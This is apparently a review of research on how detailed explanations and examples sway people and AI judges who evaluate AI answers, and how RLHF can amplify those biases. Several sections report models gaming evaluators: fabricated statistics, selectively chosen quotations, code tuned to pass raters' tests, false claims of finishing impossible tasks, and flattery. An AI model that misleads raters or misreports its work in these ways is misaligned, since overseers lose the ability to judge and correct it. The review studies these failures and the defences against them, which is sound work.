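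Research on lying is also an imperfect guide to expertise. In the Polish experiment, a statement was "true" if the speaker believed it, so someone who sincerely argued that a useless treatment works would have counted as truthful. An expert who makes an honest mistake isn't trying to hide anything, and may give as much detail as one who is right. The lie-detection studies don't compare sincere explanations of right answers with sincere explanations of wrong ones, so they can't show whether detail indicates a correct answer. Evaluators may therefore give detail too much weight even when the explanation comes from a person.

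### Four conditions that favour a weak answer

An example is most likely to make a weak answer look stronger when it is true but unrepresentative, when the explanation doesn't state how it supports the answer, when the evaluator can't think of a counterexample, or when checking takes a lot of effort. Researchers have tested the effect of unrepresentative examples, though not with AI answers. The other three conditions are inferences, some with more indirect support than others.

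*Unrepresentative examples (tested).* The farm experiment showed that a selective set of true cases can distort estimates of frequency. *Making decisions in a complex information environment* describes a study by Fagerlin and colleagues in which two groups received identical statistics about how well medical treatments worked, but one group's anecdotes were more representative of those statistics. The anecdotes significantly affected which treatment people chose. Checking that an example is true, such as that San Francisco is west of Reno, can't protect an evaluator from this kind of error, because true examples can still be unrepresentative.

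*Unstated links (mostly inferred).* If the AI mentions San Francisco and then gives its answer about Los Angeles, the reader may fill the gap without noticing. *Narrative visualizations* describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to notice flawed conclusions in media reports of scientific studies when the reports included anecdotes. This suggests that examples can distract readers from a gap in the reasoning, but it doesn't show that stating the missing step would help.

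*No counterexample (inferred).* An evaluator has a reason to doubt the rule if they think of San Diego, but not if they know only San Francisco and Seattle. *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win* (Giberson) describes an experiment on accounting decisions in which encouraging people to argue against an anecdote reduced some of its influence. This may work partly because it brings counterexamples to mind, but the experiment didn't test counterexamples separately from other counterarguments. Not every opposing case helps. A patient who recovered did little to offset Jamie's story, perhaps because neither patient could refute a claim about how often the treatment works. San Diego is more useful because it disproves the universal rule and resembles Los Angeles in the way that matters.

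*Time-consuming checks (inferred).* An example can make an evaluator less willing to check an answer by making it seem more likely to be right. Suppose checking takes four minutes, and accepting a wrong answer causes ten minutes of extra work. If she believes a detailed answer has a 67% chance of being right, she expects to lose about 3.3 minutes by accepting it unchecked, so she doesn't check. If the true chance is 51%, the expected loss is about 4.9 minutes and she should check. The example changes her decision only if checking takes between 3.3 and 4.9 minutes. If it takes less, she checks either way, and if it takes more, she is right not to check.

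## What happens when models are trained on these judgements?

In the experiments so far, the explanations stayed the same however people judged them. RLHF changes the explanations by training the model to produce more of whatever evaluators rated highly. If evaluators reward a form of explanation whether or not the answer is right, the trained model will use that form more often for both right and wrong answers.

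### How training amplifies a preference

A reward model gives each output a score, r. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two scores determines how often evaluators prefer one output to the other:

P(output 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose evaluators choose a right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, and a detailed explanation over a plain one 60% of the time, whether or not the answers are right. By the formula, being right is worth 0.85 points and detail is worth 0.41. Adding detail to every answer would therefore raise the model's average score as much as getting 48 more answers right in every hundred. Detail is also easier to supply than a right answer, because a model that can't reliably answer whether Los Angeles is west of Reno can still add facts about the two cities.

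Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

odds of adding detail after training = odds before × e^(0.41/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of a detailed answer rise about 58-fold. A model that gave detail in half its answers would now give it in 98%, although evaluators preferred detail only six times in ten. Real training rarely reaches this ideal, but it shifts the model in the same direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a similar link between preference data and a model's tendency to agree with its users.

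In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue that optimising for human approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, a model might give 100 wrong answers, 50 with obvious errors that evaluators accept 10% of the time and 50 with hidden errors that they accept 80% of the time. Evaluators would accept 45 of the 100. If training corrected 40 of the obvious errors, they would accept 41 of the remaining 60. The false acceptance rate would rise from 45% to 68%, even though the model had improved and the evaluators were no worse at spotting either kind of error. A rise in false acceptance is therefore much more worrying if the model's answers haven't become more accurate.

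### Training small models to satisfy evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model affects real evaluators' judgements of its answers. They distinguish three rewards: true correctness, which developers want but is expensive to establish; the rating a person gives in limited time; and an automatic proxy for human ratings, which developers use because asking people at every training step would cost too much. Training directly raises the proxy reward but may not raise the other two.

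The researchers trained two models that were small for the time, with about seven billion parameters each. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (about 3,800 words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it with two proxies, one that imitated human judgements of arguments in this task and another that imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

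The other model wrote Python programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the problem set.

For the questions, 35 freelance evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

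| | Questions, task-specific proxy | Questions, general proxy | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs accepted (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in right outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs (points) | −4.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
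| Change in wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs (points) | +10.8 | +8.4 | +14.4 |

Training barely improved correctness. The last two rows, derived from the first two by assuming that correctness did not change, show that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. When researchers added explanations to fixed answers, people mostly accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. After training, they accepted more wrong outputs but not clearly more right ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

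Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate can't have risen just because training corrected the obvious errors. Evaluators didn't make less effort either. They used the full three minutes on questions for both the original and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

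In a further test, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead of the proxy. The models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. Their arguments for answers were generally unconvincing, since training hadn't rewarded them for improving these arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed proxy, rather than training itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

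### What made the wrong answers convincing?

One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The original model gave a general argument about costs and submissions. The trained model produced supposed quotations full of figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The statistics were fabricated, and even if real, they would have shown a benefit to the economy, not to publishers.

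The trained model also quoted selectively. When asked whether some creatures in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens, it defended the wrong answer with fragments of the story that seemed to describe aliens. An evaluator who looked up those fragments would have seen that the quotations were real, but not that they were unrepresentative. Reading at 250 words a minute, she could have finished only about a fifth of an average passage in the time allowed.

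Some of the original model's arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their errors about cause and effect were subtler. Contradictions, like the conflicting population figures in Kim and colleagues' experiment, are one of the few clues that evaluators can use without outside knowledge, and training may remove them.

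These examples suggest that invented details helped persuade evaluators, but the study didn't isolate specificity as the cause. The original model also fabricated evidence, though evaluators found it less convincing, and training changed the logic of the arguments as well as their details. Specific explanations can't account for the programming result, because evaluators judged only the code. After training, incorrect programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

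### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the main criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but couldn't check it against the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. It could hardly learn to be right, so the easiest way to earn reward was to be persuasive.

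Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern with the general proxy. Reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the whole passage to both it and the reward model, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. Access to the passage therefore made a large difference but doesn't explain the whole change from the original result.

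According to the critics, Wen's team regards the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to study raters who can't check an answer. But the paper presents its method as a standard form of RLHF, and a developer who can give the reward model the source would normally do so. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, especially on tasks where raters can often recognise the right answer.

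The critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. A model that is right 72% of the time might still give more convincing arguments when it is wrong. False acceptance can rise while accuracy improves, as in the invented example. The programming result is also largely untested, although the critics found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

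Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human experiment with a stronger model, but there is indirect evidence that the general problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews work in which raters preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but attribute it to feedback from users, not paid raters.

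More recent models also present failed work as finished. Bowkis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. An evaluator might miss this kind of error, but the figure doesn't show whether training on human ratings caused it.

### Confident and vague answers

A model can learn to mislead raters only if they reward something other than accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that raters reward confidence. They asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of AI outputs and another to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request reduced the quality score most. Factual errors reduced it much less, perhaps because they take more effort to find.

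The researchers then told models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of outputs for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive outputs. They also thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so there was less to get wrong. If evaluators mistake caution for inaccuracy, training a model on their judgements would teach it to hide its uncertainty.

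Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings (r = 0.68), although better answers may have seemed more assertive because they were better. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. This is only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

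Later work on style complicates the idea that training simply exaggerates what raters like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. A vague response made many broad claims instead of fewer, more specific ones. People and reward models then chose between the responses in each pair.

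For vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in more than half the pairs and chose the vague response more often than people did. Across all the features, stronger versions correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (average r = −0.12) but positively with a reward model's preferences (+0.36). Reward models can therefore favour a style that the people they are supposed to imitate don't like. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may escape criticism because they are harder to prove false.

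Training could thus push explanations towards vague claims even if evaluators prefer specific ones. The pairs don't show which influence is stronger, because the vague responses covered more points but gave less detail on each. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that RLHF can encourage several kinds of indifference to truth. Some of these, such as empty rhetoric and weasel words, are vague, but unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) can be quite specific.

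Developers can reduce some of these biases by changing the training data. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs with the exaggerated version labelled as worse, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### When AI judges replace human raters

AI judges can produce the same feedback without human raters. In the October 2026 experiment by Cai and colleagues, plain explanations made 14 multimodal judges, which assess images as well as text, more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The table compares this shift in the judges' criterion with the shifts produced by other kinds of accompanying text. Negative numbers mean the judges accepted answers more readily.

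| Text shown with the answer | Average shift in criterion |
|---|---|
| Plain explanation | −0.39 |
| Reasoning generated with the answer | −0.45 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | −0.39 |
| Empty text shaped like an explanation | +0.08 |
| Reasoning from another question | +0.95 |

The two controls in the last rows show that the text had to support the answer to raise acceptance. After reading a supporting explanation or argument, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect", compared with 10% after reading empty text.

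One of the 41 persuasive techniques was to pack the argument with information. Raters scored this technique lowest for persuasive rhetoric, yet it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 14.4 percentage points when the model writing the argument could see the image. Threats, which scored highest for rhetoric, raised acceptance by 15.2 points. Dense information can apparently sway an AI judge about as much as threats can, although this technique doesn't isolate the effect of giving specific rather than general explanations.

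Knowing the subject only partly protected judges from persuasive arguments. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, but these arguments still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, helped on average. The effect of the conservative instruction varied widely among judges, raising one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowering another's by one point.

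How much this distorts training depends on what the developer compares. If every answer comes with an explanation that raises its score by the same amount, the ranking of answers doesn't change. The bias would inflate reported accuracy but wouldn't train the model to favour one explanation over another. Training goes wrong when some explanations raise the score more than others, because the model then learns to write the kind that raises it most. The judges in this experiment agreed poorly about which persuasive techniques worked best, so different judges may reward different styles.

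Asking a model to judge its own explanations is not a safe alternative, because it may repeat the mistake it made when writing them. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models applied concepts the same way when writing an output and when evaluating it. In a medical comparison, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

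The study of multimodal judges doesn't show that people would respond the same way. Cai and colleagues asked people only to rate how readable and coherent the explanations were, not to judge whether the answers were right. In the experiments on factual questions and skin cancer, explanations shifted people's criterion in the same direction but by less, and people who already had their own view leaned towards rejecting an AI's advice.

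Even if people resist these explanations better than AI judges do, they may still have to read them, because a model trained to satisfy an AI judge will give its users the kind of explanations that persuaded the judge.

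## What helps evaluators to check a specific explanation?

Training can reward invented or selective details because evaluators accept them without checking. Making details easier to check should help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones. Making evaluators more sceptical is simpler, but if they don't check the details, they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### The verifiability argument

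Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps someone verify the AI's answer, and that it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the AI reached that answer. Their standard for improvement is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

If an AI says only that a maze has a path to the exit, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. This spares her the search for a path, which may be long.

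Such explanations can help even when the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies 10% of images correctly and a person who classifies 80% correctly. If the AI's explanations let her recognise all its right answers, she can accept those and classify the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. They judged that the explanations did so in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence produced the same benefit without an explanation.

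### Details that test an answer

Two specific explanations can look alike even though only one lets the evaluator test the answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. Reading that sentence confirms the answer. In another, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but the praise is real, so checking the highlighted words makes the wrong answer more plausible.

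A relevant detail may not be enough to check an answer. Suppose the question is which of three exits has the shortest path from the entrance. A path to one exit is easy to follow but doesn't show that the paths to the other two are longer. Fok and Weld expect an explanation to help only if it shows the shortest path to every exit. Likewise, the longitude of Los Angeles doesn't show whether the city is west of Reno unless the evaluator also knows Reno's longitude.

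A failed check doesn't always show that the answer is wrong. If an AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, another path may still reach the exit. An AI could also correctly say that Reno is further west but misquote its longitude. In both cases, the evaluator should reject the explanation and work out the answer herself, so the explanation has saved her no time.

### Objections to the argument

Fok and Weld admit that their theory may seem self-evident. It also risks being circular, because they decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. They put explanations of logical reasoning problems among those that didn't, yet in the LSAT experiment, a model's explanations helped people reject wrong answers. One could reclassify the explanations to fit that result, but then the theory would predict very little. A better test would have independent judges rate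 how checkable each explanation is before anyone measures its effect.

People can also outperform an AI without verifying anything. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, one of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with a chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Some may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the chatbot's when they didn't. But that strategy doesn't explain the gain on questions about long texts, which seems to be the result Fok and Weld counted as a success.

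Complementary performance is a demanding standard. In the skin-cancer experiment, written explanations raised overall accuracy by making people follow a mostly accurate AI, which patients might welcome. Fok and Weld argue that a person who just trusts a better AI isn't overseeing it. Complementary performance is a more useful standard than overall accuracy for raters, whose job is to find the AI's mistakes.

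### What a check costs

An evaluator who can verify an answer may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to choose a maze's true exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave went through a wall.

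Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Large mazes are hard to solve alone, so the path saved much more effort there. Most of the AI's answers were right, so accuracy would probably have fallen if the path had only made evaluators more sceptical. The path therefore seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

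Presentation also mattered. Some participants got the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace on the maze themselves. These directions were as specific as the highlighted line, but people who read them relied on wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

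Rewards also affect whether people check, because checking is worthwhile only if the expected loss from accepting the answer unchecked outweighs the effort. In the fourth study, participants earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and the larger bonus reduced overreliance. For someone who expects one answer in five to be wrong, a check is worth 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants would earn those amounts in about half a second and 30 seconds, respectively. A rater who earns a flat fee per answer has even less financial reason to check.

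### Two kinds of difficulty

Explanations helped with hard mazes, but in another experiment they helped only with easy decisions. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. All saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

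The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer,

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

A score of 0 means that everyone agreed, and a score of 1 means that people agreed no more than if they had guessed at random. Scores for the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

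On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw only its predictions. This benefit shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights agreed with the mistakes slightly more often. The effect of highlights on agreement with mistakes changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, highlights made no significant difference in any group compared with having no AI. The finding is therefore suggestive at best. It also covers only wrong predictions, so we can't tell whether highlights helped people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones or just made them more sceptical on easy cases.

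The maze and biography results are compatible because "hard" means different things in the two tasks. A large maze takes effort to solve, but it has one clear solution, and a drawn path makes that solution quick to check. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions, and highlighting words doesn't show which is right. Judging whether Los Angeles is west of Reno is hard in the same way as a large maze, because an evaluator with the two longitudes can settle it. An ambiguous mole is more like a hard biography, and a detailed explanation may only make one reading seem more plausible.

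### Quotations from the source

A genuine quotation can let an evaluator test an otherwise unsupported claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations guaranteed to match the web pages word for word, reasons about each claim and decides whether the sentence is accurate.

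The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, of which it judged only 60.5% correctly. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated such sentences with different parts of the fact-checker's output or with no help. Overall accuracy improved significantly only when people saw search results and quotations without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict.

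In the table, the last two rows treat the fact-checker's verdict as the answer to accept or reject, although these raters never saw it.

| | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Raters correct when the fact-checker was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Raters correct when the fact-checker was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| Discrimination d′ | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Criterion c | −0.13 | −0.23 |

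Quotations raised discrimination by about a third of a standard deviation and barely changed the criterion. Search results alone had no clear effect, so the benefit probably came from having the relevant passage picked out. In a follow-up, raters with quotations judged about 15 sentences an hour, compared with an average of about 14 across the ten original groups. Reading quotations therefore doesn't seem to take much extra time, although neither figure isolates the time spent reading them.

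Checking that a quotation's words appear in the source catches invented quotations but not selective ones. For example, the story fragments that Wen and colleagues' model quoted would have passed this check. Jain and colleagues therefore warned raters that a genuine quotation might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

### Splitting an explanation into claims

Some of Jain and colleagues' raters also saw each sentence broken into separate claims, with the fact-checker's reasoning about each. When this list came with verdicts, raters were correct 84–86% of the time if the fact-checker was right, the best result of any group. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters if it was wrong. They had become more willing to accept the fact-checker's conclusion, and their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

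The list of claims still helped without verdicts when the fact-checker was right, and the harm when the fact-checker was wrong was not statistically significant. A list may therefore be safer if it leaves the judgement to the rater. None of these groups had to split the sentences into claims themselves. Doing so would take longer but might make them think harder.

Recchia and colleagues tried splitting answers into individual facts using AI models alone. One model split the answers, another program checked each fact against search results, and a model combined the results into a final decision. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

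Splitting an explanation into separate claims can miss errors, because an answer can be wrong even when every claim in its explanation is true. For example, an evaluator who confirms the facts about Los Angeles and Reno still hasn't tested the unstated assumption that the coast runs north to south.

### Opposing arguments and critiques

Reading the case against an answer could show an evaluator where to look for a mistake. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four difficult two-option questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. All participants could ask questions of a chatbot whose answers were right three times out of four, and half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both options.

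People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and the researchers found no comparable drop in accuracy when it was right. This result was exploratory, though, and the overall difference in accuracy, 73% against 69%, was not statistically significant. Neither group was more accurate than the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time.

The arguments made people more cautious. On average, participants who had read them multiplied their odds on the chatbot's answer by about three, compared with about five for those who hadn't. Under Bayes' rule, the correct factor for an AI that is right 75% of the time on two-option questions is 0.75/0.25, or three. Yet the final probabilities of those who read the arguments were slightly less accurate overall, perhaps because trusting the chatbot confidently improves accuracy when it is usually right. The evidence that the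 arguments made people more sceptical is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants spent about seven minutes per question, but that includes their conversations with the chatbot, so it is unclear how much time the arguments added.

Jain and colleagues tested a similar one-round debate by showing raters two complete outputs from the fact-checker, one for each verdict. Raters did about as well as without help, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong, and significantly worse than with quotations. They may have ignored the two long, opposing arguments.

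A critique looks for faults in an answer without necessarily defending an alternative. In older work that Jain and colleagues describe, a critic model called CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Its more thorough critiques also contained more invented problems. An evaluator therefore has to check the critique too, which takes more time, and an invented problem could lead her to reject a right answer.

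### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An evaluator who commits to her own answer first has something to compare with the AI's. The best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, tried several ways to make people think before relying on an AI, such as delaying its explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these methods made people accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. People seem to have become more reluctant to accept predictions in general, without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Participants in the 2021 test performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

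The physicians in the skin-disease experiment deferred to the AI less if they gave a diagnosis before seeing its answer, but their final accuracy was about the same. Answering first is probably most useful when the evaluator knows the subject. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people were right only 55% of the time before they consulted the chatbot, barely better than guessing.

Recording a guess with a slider takes seconds, while working out a proper answer can take as long as doing the whole task alone. None of these experiments shows how long an evaluator needs to spend on their own answer to benefit.

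### When evaluators expect the AI to be right

Careful research doesn't necessarily protect an evaluator who already believes an AI is reliable. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them the AI was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

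After their research, participants were even more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any claim in an explanation, whether or not it was relevant to the answer.

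The experiment didn't vary what participants believed about the AI, so it can't show that the belief caused the error. There may also have been misleading evidence online about the questions the AI got wrong. But the AI's answers apparently gave people little or no overall benefit. Ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment.

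Half of the main group also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but this didn't help. Those who received the questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. They moved less towards the AI's answer when it was right but no less when it was wrong, so if anything the guidance made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

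Research questions suggested by an AI can waste time. In one example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 sensibly suggested looking up both words, but it also suggested checking the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was identical in the two options, so that check could only make the AI seem more reliable.

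### Warnings about error

A warning is the quickest remedy, since it takes seconds to read. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants decided whether a patient had a disease based on whether an image of tissue showed more dark or light cells. They classified 60 images, in most groups with an AI that made systematic mistakes, and then 25 more without it.

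In the first experiment, with 175 people, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song had found no difference in effect between these equivalent statements. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In the third, with 243, people who read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

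Participants who accept fewer wrong suggestions may be better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, or they may just be more sceptical of all of them. The warned participants were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes once they worked without it, which suggests that some had kept looking at the cells and didn't just distrust the AI. They could do this because the evidence was in front of them, since a warning alone doesn't show whether a figure in an explanation is false.

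Warnings can also fail. Jain and colleagues told their raters in several places that the fact-checker might mislead them, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much.

### Help from another model

Another model can also decide which answers need a human evaluator. Jain and colleagues had the fact-checking model rate the 85% of sentences it was most confident about and gave people the rest. The combined ratings were 89.3% accurate when people had no help and 91.3% when they had search results and quotations. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of people alone was right for 80.6% of sentences.

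This saves people a lot of time, but no person checks most of the sentences. By the published figures, the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences that no person rated. The method depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. It was a fairly good guide here, but it might not be for a model that has learned to sound convincing.

Quotations also helped less as raters gained practice. In a later round, raters working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and adding quotations no longer clearly improved accuracy. The fact-checker's full output, which included verdicts and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate overall. Developers would therefore need to keep testing whether such help still benefits their raters.

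### A procedure for rating an answer with an example

The following procedure suits an answer that comes with a concrete example, such as the claim that Los Angeles is west of Reno because San Francisco is. No experiment has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. **Record your own answer before reading the AI's.** If you don't know, write that down. A guess shouldn't count as evidence.
2. **Ask what would be different if the AI were wrong.** Here, Los Angeles would have a smaller western longitude than Reno, so those two numbers are the facts to check.
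3. **Check those facts in an independent source.** If the AI quotes a document, read the text around the quotation. Ignore any check that would come out the same either way, such as whether San Francisco really is west of Reno.
4. **If you can't find a deciding fact, test the link between the example and the answer.** State the rule that the example needs, then look for a case that breaks it and is closer to the one in question. Here, that case is San Diego.
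5. **Stop at a time limit you set beforehand.** If you still haven't checked anything that could expose a mistake, mark the answer as unverified. If the form requires a choice, rely on how often the system is right about similar questions, not on how vivid the example is.
6. **Rate the explanation separately.** The San Francisco example may earn a high mark for clarity even though the answer it supports is wrong.
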